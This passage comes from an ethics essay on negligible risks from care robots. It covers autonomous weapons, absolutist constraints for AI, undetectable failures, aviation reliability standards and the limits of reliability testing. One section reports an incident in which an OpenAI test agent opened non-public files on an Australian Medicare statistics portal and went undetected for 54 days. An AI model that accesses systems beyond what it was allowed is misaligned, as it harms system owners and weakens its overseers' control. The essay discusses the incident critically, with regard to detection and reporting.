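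Thomson describes nearly the reverse case. A man comes home and flips his light switch, as he does every evening. Through coincidences nobody could have predicted, this releases a small lightning flash in the house next door, which just misses the neighbour. People are reluctant to say that he acted wrongly. Thomson thinks this is because they assume an act can be wrong only if the person who does it is at fault, and she rejects that assumption.

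A manufacturer that ships uninspected robots that all happen to be sound resembles Smith with the empty pistol, while one whose robot contains an undiscoverable defect resembles the man at the light switch. Under Steigleder's test, only the manufacturer that skipped the inspection acted wrongly. Thomson's position allows that the manufacturer of the defective robot did something it ought not to have done, though it was not at fault. Steigleder's test is more useful to a manufacturer deciding how to act, because nobody can follow a rule that depends on undiscoverable facts.

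John Oberdiek has suggested a different account of the wrong, based on freedom. In his example, hidden traps around a person limit where she can safely walk, even if she never discovers or steps into one. Steigleder answers that roadworks also force people to change their route, but do not violate their rights if the holes are visible and well secured. The traps seem wrong because of the danger rather than the lost options, and a frail patient in a robot's arms has few options to lose anyway.

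According to a research project at Stockholm University, a right against a risk of harm may be stronger for one person than for another, because people's attitudes to risk are evidence of how much they value what the right protects. A very cautious patient might then have a stronger claim than one who goes skydiving. Since the manufacturer can't fit a different pin to suit each patient's temperament, it would have to build for cautious patients or let them refuse the robot. It would also need to make sure that nobody was given a worse machine because they take risks for fun.

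### Fairness in the use of autonomous weapons

Simpson and Müller apply individual justification to weapons that choose and attack targets without a person directing each attack. They answer Robert Sparrow, who argued that such weapons are impermissible because nobody would be responsible for their unjust killings. They think the crucial question is whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly.

Their account begins with a tolerance level, their term for the degree of reliability a system ought to have. This level depends on what the system is worth, what greater reliability would cost, and who would suffer from a failure. A bridge might collapse in a flood that comes once in 300 years, but making it strong enough to survive could use resources that would do more good elsewhere.

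Simpson and Müller reject the view that weapons must be perfectly reliable. Its defenders could argue that an army using robots protects its own soldiers by putting the other side's civilians at risk without their consent. Simpson and Müller reply that human soldiers already put those civilians at risk, so the civilians gain whenever their risk of unjust death is lower from a force with robots than from an all-human force. Similarly, a new dam exposes the villagers below it to the danger that it will burst, but they are safer overall if floods used to kill more people than the dam will.

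The soldiers gain more than the civilians, and Simpson and Müller return to Lenman's population to ask whether this is unfair. They imagine a policy that removes the risk for 10 million people and lowers it from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in a million for the other 10 million. Giving everyone a risk of 1 in 2 million would be fairer and would result in the same ten expected deaths. But this equal policy is not available, because robot weapons take soldiers out of danger whatever happens to civilians. Since everyone is safer than before, Simpson and Müller think the civilians could reasonably agree. They require r₂ to be lower than r₁ and as low as is technologically feasible.

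The comparison with r₁ assumes that the war is already happening. If robots halved the risk to civilians in each war but made wars three times as frequent, civilians would be 50% more likely to die. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that the weapons might make it too easy to go to war, and they present their conditions as necessary, not sufficient. Even so, a civilian deciding whether to accept these weapons would want to know her lifetime risk, not only her risk in a war that has already started.

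An average can also hide a higher risk to a particular person. Simpson and Müller suggest that robots could identify pickup trucks with heavy machine guns mounted on the back. A farmer who carries irrigation pipes in his pickup may be in more danger from such a robot than from a soldier who would look more closely, even if the robots make most of his neighbours safer. The reasoning Simpson and Müller take from Lenman requires a justification the farmer could accept, and the average r₂ does not provide one.

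Their conditions are also stricter than the standard in their own bridge example. Engineers may stop strengthening a bridge when the money would do more good elsewhere, but "as low as is technologically feasible" sets no limit on cost. Taken literally, the conditions would forbid the lifting robots because of the risk to the daughter. Lifting by hand does not endanger her, so r₁ is zero, and the robots' risk of 1 in 200 million is higher. Perhaps conditions that make sense for autonomous weapons are too strict for machines that help people.

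Others object that the fairness of the risk is irrelevant. Simpson and Müller consider the objections that being hunted by a machine is uniquely horrible and that killing by machine fails to respect the victim. They expect both reactions to fade as robots become familiar, as happened with artillery. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concedes that if the weapons are only a means by which people kill, the case against them rests on an essentially conventional idea of respect. He thinks this is still enough to demand a prohibition. If conventions determine what counts as an insult, the expectation that people will eventually stop feeling insulted is a weak justification for insulting them now.

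### An absolute prohibition that tolerates small risks

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues that advanced AI systems that make moral choices themselves should be trained to obey absolute constraints, such as a ban on killing that no amount of good can override. If an AI system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to be right.

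Such a machine risks paralysis, as a theory of rights does. A robot that refused every action with any chance of killing someone could never lift a patient, but one that refused only actions certain to kill could take appalling risks. Barrington proposes that the machine calculate each action's expected "deontic weight", a measure of how far the action would uphold or violate the machine's duties, and round the result to the nearest multiple of some number n. The machine then chooses the action with the best rounded figure and breaks ties by ordinary expected value.

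Suppose killing one person has a weight of −1 and the robot rounds to the nearest 0.001. An hour of lifting has an expected weight of −0.0000000001, which rounds to zero, so the robot may lift if that does more good than harm. The bad software update has a one in 5 million chance of killing 5 million people, so its expected weight is −1. The rule would normally forbid an AI system in charge of the fleet from installing it, whereas a probability threshold of one in a million would let the system ignore the danger. Rounding the expected weight is therefore a clear improvement on ignoring small probabilities.

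The rule has an odd consequence that Barrington accepts. Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber with one of its 100 chambers loaded. He has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If the loaded chamber is in place, pulling the trigger will kill Amber but prevent many other deaths. Otherwise, it will only frighten her. Ronnie ought not to pull the trigger if he knows the chamber is loaded, because killing is forbidden, or if he knows it is empty, because he would frighten her for nothing. But if he doesn't know, and a 1% risk rounds to zero, he ought to pull it. This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if people ought to do the same thing in either case, they ought to do it when they don't know which case they are in. Barrington replies that a 1% risk is too small for the duty not to kill to apply but large enough for the possible rescue to count.

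Splitting up a risk is a more serious problem for the robots. Barrington notes that an agent could divide one forbidden risk into many small ones, each of which rounds to zero. He suggests rounding more finely after an agent has already taken some risk. But each of the 5 million robots adds only 0.0000002 expected deaths a year, so its own total would stay near zero while the fleet killed a patient a year. If the robots instead shared a record and had to stop when their total reached 0.0005, the point at which rounding no longer gives zero, they would reach that limit in less than five hours. A patient who asked to get up that afternoon would have to stay in bed because other people had been lifted in the morning, which would be hard to justify to her because her own risk was the same as theirs.

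Barrington lets n vary with the context, and he offers the model as a proof of concept, without experiments. He suggests, among other things, training a system by punishing it for taking an unacceptable risk even when things turn out well, for example when it prescribes a headache pill that had a 50% chance of killing the patient and the patient recovers. This teaches the machine to judge its actions beforehand, as ex ante contractualists do. But the constraint would not protect a patient from most malfunctions, because it relies on the machine's own estimate of the danger. A robot with a worn force sensor would keep squeezing because it had calculated that the lift was safe.

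## Whether it matters that a failure cannot be detected

Half of the people the lifting robots kill appear to have died of illness or old age, and nobody will ever learn otherwise. One version of the de minimis principle would let the manufacturer ignore those deaths when it makes decisions. On this version, a risk is negligible if nobody could scientifically establish afterwards whether the harm had occurred. Lundgren and Stefánsson take this wording from Peterson, who calls it the non-detectability view and rejects it.

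Hansson observes in *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000) that people usually assume this without stating it, but he found an open statement of it by the Health Physics Society, an association of radiation-safety specialists. In 1996 the Society advised against numerical risk estimates for anyone who received less than 5 rem in a year or 10 rem in a lifetime on top of natural background radiation. It wrote that below those doses "zero health effects is the most likely outcome".

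That is true of one person but not of a large group. Shrader-Frechette cites an American government estimate from 1974 that one rad of radiation, which for X-rays is about the same as one rem, causes about 0.0002 cancers. At that rate, a lifetime dose of 10 rem carries a one in 500 chance of cancer. If 1,000 people each receive that dose, the expected number of cancers is two, and the chance of none is about 14%.

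People have some understandable reasons for thinking that an undetectable failure does not matter. If nobody can establish that a robot killed a patient, her family will never know that they have grounds for complaint, no court can order compensation, and no engineer will repair the robot because of her death. The lack of evidence also makes it less certain that anyone was harmed. A regulator that acts on deaths nobody can confirm may be spending money to prevent deaths that would never have happened, and no later observation would reveal the mistake. Sumner and Gilmour report that people sometimes call the deaths predicted from low doses of radiation "theoretical" or "notional".

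But being unsure whether any deaths occur is different from being unable to identify the victims. The radiation predictions assume that any extra dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer. If that is wrong, there may be no deaths. A regulator that gives the assumption a 50% chance of being true, and expects no deaths if it is false, should halve the predicted number. It has no reason to reduce the number again because the deaths could not be told apart from other cancer deaths.

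### Three groups of a thousand people

Hansson uses an invented example in which only detectability varies. Each of three groups of 1,000 people is exposed to a different substance, which raises their risk of one disease by 0.5 percentage points. Lundgren and Stefánsson retell the example with deaths instead of illnesses.

| | Substance A | Substance B | Substance C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | A rare liver cancer | Leukaemia | Lung cancer |
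| Expected deaths without the substance | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Expected deaths with it | 5 | 15 | 105 |
| Standard deviation without it | 0 | 3.1 | 9.5 |

The standard deviation measures how much a count typically differs from its average by chance. For n people who each have a probability p of dying, it is √(n × p × (1 − p)). For lung cancer that is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5.

Doctors can identify all five victims of substance A, because almost nobody else gets this liver cancer. With substance B, they cannot tell which five of the 15 leukaemia patients would otherwise have stayed healthy, but Hansson says that the rise in the total is clearly distinguishable from chance. His claim is optimistic for a group of 1,000, since 15 or more deaths would occur without the substance about 8% of the time, and statisticians usually want this probability to be below 5%. With 10,000 people, the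 rise would be clear. With substance C, doctors cannot detect the harm even from the total, because 105 or more deaths would occur by chance nearly a third of the time.

Each substance kills five people, yet the non-detectability view would let a manufacturer ignore the victims of substance C but not those of substance A. The difference depends only on how many other people die of the same disease and how many records somebody compares. Among 100,000 people, substance C would cause 500 extra deaths against a standard deviation of 95, which any competent statistician would notice. But the view would let a company that sold it in a hundred towns of 1,000 people ignore those deaths as long as nobody combined the towns' records.

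A defender of the view could object that if deaths from substance C cannot be distinguished from chance variation, it is unclear how anyone found out that the substance adds 0.5 percentage points. Hansson answers that scientists can learn how a substance damages the body and infer its effects without counting victims. Similarly, the robots' manufacturer could put a dummy in a robot's arms, measure the force on the dummy's chest, and ask cardiologists what that force would do to a frail heart. Hansson adds that evidence too weak for a textbook may still justify changing how people use a technology.

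Untraceable deaths caused by the robots are much harder to detect than deaths from substance C. If one patient in ten dies of other causes each year, the fleet's 5 million patients suffer 500,000 such deaths, with a standard deviation of about 670. The robots could kill 600 people a year in ways that looked natural and raise the total by less than one standard deviation. On the non-detectability view, the manufacturer could ignore all 600 deaths.

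The non-detectability view also implies that making fatal failures harder to detect would be an improvement, even if they were just as frequent. Suppose engineers are choosing between two robot arms with the same rate of fatal failure. One fails by visibly crushing the patient's chest, and the other by causing a heart attack an hour later. On the non-detectability view, the second arm is better because its victims do not count. Patients have no reason to prefer the second arm, and their families have a reason to want the first.

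The view is also very lax as a general threshold. Hansson's rule of thumb is that epidemiological studies can reliably detect a cause of death only if it raises the existing risk by about a tenth or more. The lifetime risk of dying from a common disease such as coronary disease is around one in ten, so a study might miss something that kills one person in a hundred. Even the highest thresholds people usually propose, around one in 10,000, are a hundred times stricter.

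### Effects that nobody can feel

Philosophers have argued more about effects too small to feel than about deaths nobody can trace. The fifth of Parfit's (1984) "mistakes in moral mathematics" is to think that imperceptible effects cannot make an act wrong. In one of his examples, a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert while other people decide whether to pour their own pints of water into a cart to be shared among them. Each pint gives every wounded man an extra thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to feel.

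Parfit argues that pain can lessen by an amount too small to notice. No wounded man notices the difference that one extra pint in the cart makes to his pain. If pain could not change without the sufferer noticing, each extra pint would leave his pain at least as bad as before. Then, if "at least as bad as" is transitive, his pain after 900 more pints, when he has a full pint to drink, would be at least as bad as when he had a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. By the same reasoning, when each of a thousand torturers presses a button that makes a victim's pain imperceptibly worse, each has added to the pain.

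Parfit had also appealed to what people do together, but he took this back in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), writing that "we never need to appeal to these effects". Others argue that the wrong lies in the risk. Shrader-Frechette's approach also applies to the torturers, since each press of the button moves the victim closer to the point where he will feel more pain. Spiekermann argues in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (2014) that people act wrongly when they ignore the risk that their act, combined with others, will have an effect that somebody perceives.

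The puzzle is hardest for anyone who thinks a series of changes can make a situation worse even though no single change affects its value. *Perceiving Imperceptible Harms* calls this the "ex nihilo" claim, because the badness seems to come from nothing.

An untraceable death does not raise this puzzle, because only its cause is hidden. In Parfit's desert case, people know who poured each pint of water but may doubt that one pint helps anybody. When someone dies from an untraceable cause, nobody doubts that something terrible has happened. Someone who rejects Parfit's argument about unfelt pain can therefore still count every untraceable death in full. Hansson had reassessed Parfit's fifth mistake in *The Moral Significance of Indetectable Effects* (1999). His example of three substances avoids the dispute about pain because the substances cause cancer, which is a harm on any account.

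### What detection changes

Detection matters a great deal once the harm has happened. Shrader-Frechette writes that fallout from nuclear tests reached about 400,000 American servicemen between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of them or their survivors claimed that the radiation had caused injuries and deaths, but the link was so difficult to prove that courts had awarded benefits to only ten men by the time of the reports she cites.

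Courts can sometimes work around missing evidence. In a Michigan case that she also describes, several companies had sold the drug diethylstilbestrol (DES), and nobody could establish which company had supplied which victim. The court held all of them liable in proportion to their shares of the state's market. That solution would not help the robots' victims, because the manufacturer is obvious but the victims are hard to identify. There is one untraced death every two years among 500,000 ordinary deaths a year, so each bereaved family has about a one in a million chance of having a claim. If compensation for a death were $6 million, each family's proportionate share would be $6.

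A manufacturer that doesn't have to pay for untraced deaths also has too little reason to prevent them. All the fleet's deaths cost $1.20 a year per robot, but the traced ones cost only 60 cents. Suppose a better sensor would prevent every death and cost $1 a year per robot. The sensor is worth buying, but a manufacturer that considered only its own compensation bill would leave it out. A regulator could correct this by doubling the payment for each traced death, provided it knew that half the deaths go untraced.

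The loss of information may be worse than the loss of compensation. Tracing one death can reveal a fault in a program that all 5 million robots share, and engineers can then repair every robot. If nobody traces the death, the robots keep running the faulty program, and the next design may repeat the mistake.

Whether a failure is detected does not change how much blame the manufacturer deserves. If two companies skip the same inspection, and one company's robot crushes a patient while the other's causes a heart attack that looks natural, the companies have been equally careless. Only the first, however, is likely to learn that its robot harmed someone.

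The motives for the non-detectability view therefore support nearly the opposite view. If nobody will compensate for a death or learn from it, the patient's only protection is prevention. That is a reason to take at least as much care to prevent an undetectable failure as to prevent an equally likely one that everybody would notice.

### How long a fault stays hidden

A manufacturer also has some control over how much it fails to notice. Suppose each robot has a mechanical limiter to stop a misjudged grip from killing the patient, and the limiter can break without any outward sign. How long the limiter stays broken depends on how often someone checks it.

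Let limiters break at a rate of r per hour, and let technicians check each one every T hours and repair it at once. If rT is small, the chance that a limiter breaks between two checks is about rT. A break is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average the limiter stays broken for half of it. The share of time for which it is out of action is therefore

rT × ½ = rT/2

With a failure rate of one in a million per hour and yearly checks, T is 8,760 hours and the share is 0.44%. With monthly checks, the share is 0.04%.

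The one in ten billion chance of a fatal failure can be broken down in this way. Suppose the yearly checks are already in place and the fleet's robots dangerously misjudge their grip 228 times a year. The limiter stops all but 0.44% of these errors, which leaves one death a year. Changing only the schedule gives these results:

| Checks on the limiter | Share of time out of action | Expected deaths a year |
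|---|---|---|
| None in ten years | 4.3% | Nearly 10 |
| Yearly | 0.44% | 1 |
| Monthly | 0.04% | 0.08 |
| Daily | 0.0012% | 0.003 |

The low failure rate is partly a result of the inspections, so a manufacturer can't cite the rate as a reason to skip them. Without inspections, the fleet would kill nearly ten times as many people.

More checking is not always worth the money. If a check takes five minutes of a technician's time at $30 an hour, yearly checks on 5 million robots cost $12.5 million. They prevent nearly nine deaths a year, which is worth about $52 million at Adler's price for a life. Monthly checks would cost another $137.5 million a year and prevent less than one more death. But if the robot could test its own limiter every morning before the first lift, daily checks might cost almost nothing. Meeting the duty to check is therefore largely a matter of designing machines whose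 faults are easy to find.

The US Federal Aviation Administration adopted a similar order of priorities for large aircraft. Its *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires manufacturers to eliminate, as far as is practical, hidden failures that would be hazardous or catastrophic in combination with another failure or event. Where elimination is impractical, manufacturers must minimise how long the failures stay hidden. The requirement does not apply if the system would meet the ordinary safety targets even with the hidden failure already present.

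A stricter test applies when just two failures would cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that it is impractical to make the system more tolerant of faults and that a catastrophe remains unlikely after either hidden failure. For any one active failure, the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with it must add up to no more than one in 1,000. If inspections are needed to prevent such combinations, the manufacturer must list them among the aircraft's mandatory limitations.

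The FAA says that poorly controlled hidden failures had contributed to accidents and other incidents. Its earlier rules allowed it to certify an aircraft with a hidden fault that needed only one more failure to cause an accident, and inspections for such faults were an industry practice that the law did not require. The FAA first proposed a limit of one in 1,000 on the probability of each significant hidden failure that could not practically be eliminated. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would be burdensome where several other things would also have to go wrong, and the FAA moved the general limit into its guidance.

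Once the robots' limiter has broken, one further failure is enough to endanger a patient. The chance that the limiter breaks between yearly checks is about 0.88%, which would exceed a limit of one in 1,000. Monthly checks would lower the chance to 0.07%, but monthly visits by a technician are so expensive that a manufacturer facing such a limit would have a strong reason to build in the morning self-test.

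### Arguments against a duty to look

A duty to look for defects could become endless, since there is always another component to open or another record to read. The limit should depend on how the time and money needed for the next check compare with the harm it would prevent. Nobody can have a duty to search for a defect that cannot be found, though whether the law should excuse a company for missing one is a separate question.

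Even when a fault is easy to find, searching for its victims would often be hopeless. A robot works around each patient for 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If ordinary deaths are spread evenly over the year, about 114,000 patients will die during those hours by coincidence. Doctors would have to perform more than 100,000 post-mortems to look for roughly one victim every two years, and many families would object. Checking the limiter or reading the robot's record of the force it used would be cheaper and more informative.

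False alarms are a more practical worry. When a self-test wrongly stops a robot, the patient must be lifted by hand, which is ten times as dangerous. But lifting every patient by hand would kill ten people a year, so false alarms would have to keep about a tenth of the robots out of use before they caused as many deaths as the self-test prevented. Only a very badly designed fleet would have that many false alarms.

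A third worry is that companies have an incentive not to look for failures. A company that searches its records may find failures that embarrass it or expose it to lawsuits, while a rival that never searches keeps a clean reputation. A company might even delete its records so that nobody could find out what its machines had done. On the non-detectability view, a manufacturer could treat some of its risks as negligible because it planned to wipe every robot's force record each night. This is a strong objection to the view, but companies are tempted to leave failures undiscovered whether or not anyone accepts the view.

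### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) was researching public spending on medicine. It opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said that its models had taken actions it did not intend, and that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

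Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from documents that the Australian government released in November. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

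The breach went undetected for 54 days, although OpenAI had records that made it detectable. Australia might have remained unaware of it. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

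The delay mostly affected correction rather than compensation, since little direct harm seems to have resulted. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach, and someone with worse intentions could have found the same weakness.

For 29 of those days, OpenAI knew about the breach and had not told the agency. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Checking first can avoid wasting the recipient's time with a mistaken warning, but Services Australia could do its own checking. It took the portal offline five days after the email arrived. If the email had arrived on 12 August and the agency had acted as quickly, the portal would have gone offline four weeks sooner. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned it was better to inform people early, even with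 partial information.

Searching for undetected failures can be expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic, a competitor, told the same inquiry that it was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it searched.

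OpenAI faced calls for legal action over a breach that it had reported itself. The criticism of its delay was fair, but other companies might conclude that it is safer not to search for breaches. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Mandatory reporting would address the 29 days OpenAI took to report the breach but not the 54 days it took to find it, since a company can report only what it has found. To shorten the time to detection, a regulator would also have to require regular searches, as the FAA does when it makes an inspection mandatory whether or not anyone suspects a fault.

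## Whether anyone can know that a failure is that improbable

A manufacturer has to know how improbable a fault is, whether it wants to ignore the fault because it is improbable, weighs every risk in proportion to its probability, or has to justify the risk to each patient. In practice, manufacturers have to estimate the probability from calculations, tests and experience with similar machines, and none of these works well for a rate as low as one in ten billion per hour.

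### Calculating a rare failure from common ones

A single robot would need more than a million years to complete ten billion hours of work, so engineers usually break a rare failure down into events they can count. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, which concerns a radiotherapy machine, describes a method for doing this called fault-tree analysis. The analyst starts with a hazard and traces its immediate causes, then their causes, until every branch ends in a basic event such as the failure of a resistor. The analyst adds the probabilities of rare causes if any one of them could produce the hazard alone, and multiplies them if the causes must occur together and are independent.

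The lifting robots' failure rate comes from a small fault tree of this kind, in which a patient dies only if a dangerous grip coincides with a broken limiter. Dangerous grips occur at a rate of 228 in 10 billion hours, and a limiter is out of action 0.44% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives a failure rate of one in ten billion per hour.

Both inputs are easier to measure than the result. Technicians can count the broken limiters they find, and the robots can record how hard they squeeze. But the result is right only if the limiter is no more likely to be broken when a grip goes wrong than at other times, and the analyst has not left out a branch.

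### What "remote" means in aviation

Aviation regulators have attached numbers to words such as "remote" since 1982. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft, defines four classes of failure and limits how serious the effects of each may be:

| Term | Meaning | Approximate probability per flight hour | Worst effect allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
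| Probable | Expected at least once in the life of each aircraft | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | Minor, such as some discomfort |
| Remote | Not expected in each aircraft, but may happen several times across a number of them | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | Major, possibly including injuries |
| Extremely remote | May happen a few times in the total life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous, including a small number of deaths among people other than the flight crew |
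| Extremely improbable | Not expected in the total life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ or less | Catastrophic, with two or more deaths |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the limit of 10⁻⁹ comes from a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. The limit also depends on an assumed round number of 100 failure conditions in a large aircraft that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the target among them allows each to contribute no more than one accident per billion hours.

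A lifting robot's failure kills one patient, so it would count as hazardous rather than catastrophic. The limit for hazardous failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and at that rate the fleet could kill 1,000 people a year. The robots' actual failure rate is a tenth of even the strictest limit. But the failure still does not fit the description of "extremely improbable", because the manufacturer expects one every year.

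The verbal and numerical standards don't match for the robots because their fleet is so large. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That implies roughly 100 million flight hours, and the robots work a hundred times as many hours in a single year. A robot manufacturer that used aviation's failure rate without considering the size of its own fleet would be applying a much weaker standard than aircraft have to meet.

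The FAA also says that a quantitative analysis is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable, and it does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of mistakes by crews or maintenance staff. This affects the robots' figure of 0.44%, which assumes that technicians check every limiter on time and notice every break. For single parts, the FAA's approach is nearly the reverse of the de minimis principle, because designers of aircraft must assume that any single part can fail during a flight, whatever its probability, and make sure that its failure would not be catastrophic.

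### What testing can show

Suppose a machine has a constant failure rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If λn is 3, that chance is about 5%, so a higher failure rate would make a clean record of n hours even less likely. Statisticians therefore say that after n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about

3/n

To bring this bound down to 10⁻¹⁰, the manufacturer needs 30 billion hours without a fatal failure, which would take the entire fleet three years. If half the deaths its robots cause are never traced to them, it needs six years without a traced death. The manufacturer will probably not get this evidence even if its claim is exactly right, because a fleet that kills one patient a year on average has only a 5% chance of killing nobody in three years.

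Testing before sale is far slower. A thousand robots lifting dummies day and night would complete 8.76 million hours in a year and need about 3,400 years to reach 30 billion. After one year without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At that rate, the full fleet would kill about 3,400 people a year.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is the same hourly rate as the robots'. They calculate that engineers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000. Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the program has little to do. A program that receives one input a day and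 takes a tenth of a second to process it could be tested to this standard in 1.3 years, but flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second. A robot that adjusts its grip continuously is closer to the flight-control software. Simulated lifts might run faster, but then the result depends on how closely the simulated patients resemble real ones.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a perfect test. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance of surviving a further t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

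t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The observer should therefore give the machine only a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. After the year-long test of 1,000 robots, the chance that the whole fleet gets through its first year without a death would be less than one in a thousand, compared with 37% if the manufacturer's claimed rate were correct.

A manufacturer may have evidence from other robots that it built with the same methods and that turned out to be very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini offer a formula for how much this evidence should help. If all n earlier projects succeeded, and the observer again starts without an opinion, the expected probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so the chance of missing the target is one in twelve. The formula treats the projects as equally difficult, but a company's newest robot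 is often its most ambitious.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. An attempted repair can introduce a worse fault, so a long record from before a software update is weaker evidence about the updated program. This is a particular problem for robots with learned controllers, which their makers may retrain every few months.

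Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that some products containing complex software have proved extremely dependable in use, but they claim that nobody could have established this beforehand. Regulators have had to make decisions despite this problem. According to *Design for Validation*, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

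### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers often try to get around the limits of testing by combining several less reliable parts. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, give an example of three programs written by different teams to do the same job. The programs run once a second, and the system follows the majority. Each program has a one in a million chance of giving a wrong answer on any run. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same run is about three in a trillion, or about one in 100 million over an hour. Without independence, the hourly chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

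Testing cannot settle which figure is right. To show that two programs almost never fail together, engineers would have to observe them for about as long as they would need to test the complete system. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs made a system more reliable, but much less so than if the programs had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle. For example, a resident's unusual request beside a noisy lawnmower might confuse both of a robot's controllers.

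The robots' fault tree has the same weakness. Suppose that in one of every hundred dangerous grips, whatever caused the controller's error also disables the limiter, as a voltage surge might. These shared failures would kill 2.3 patients a year, raising total annual deaths from 1 to about 3.3. More frequent checks would not prevent the extra deaths, because each limiter works until the moment it is needed. An analyst who multiplied the probabilities without considering shared causes would underestimate the number of deaths by more than two thirds.

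The FAA deals with this by counting any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Since the FAA doesn't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, a manufacturer can't comply just by installing two copies of the same program.

Shared software also weakens the evidence from a large fleet. Ten billion hours of operation provide evidence about faults with random triggers, such as an awkward posture or a worn sensor, but little about a fault that will appear in every robot on the same date, because every robot has run through the same dates and none has reached that one. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly kept within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

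### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Even a careful calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when an expert gives the probability of a disaster, the figure is really the probability of the disaster if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

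P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The reader should then put the overall chance at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

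For the robots, suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed and that the true rate of fatal failure is one in a million per hour. The overall rate is

0.999 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹

This is eleven times the manufacturer's claim. Each patient's risk over a year rises from 0.2 to 2.2 in a million, and the expected number of deaths across the fleet rises from one to eleven. A patient who ignores risks below one in a million can no longer ignore this one. Lifting by hand causes ten fatal falls, so a small doubt about the analysis is enough to reverse the comparison between robots and nurses.

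Even if engineers redesigned the robot and calculated a rate of 10⁻⁴⁰ per hour, the overall rate would still be about 10⁻⁹ if their analysis were as doubtful as before. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes this point about the Large Hadron Collider. A physicist had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole would cause a disaster, and the paper argues that the chance of an error in such an estimate is much greater than the estimated risk.

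Ord and colleagues test whether one in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for the chance of a flaw by looking at how often experts make mistakes elsewhere. One statistical model they cite suggests that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. These are loose comparisons, since a retracted biomedical paper is not much like a fault tree, but they make it hard to believe that an engineering analysis has only a one in a billion chance of error.

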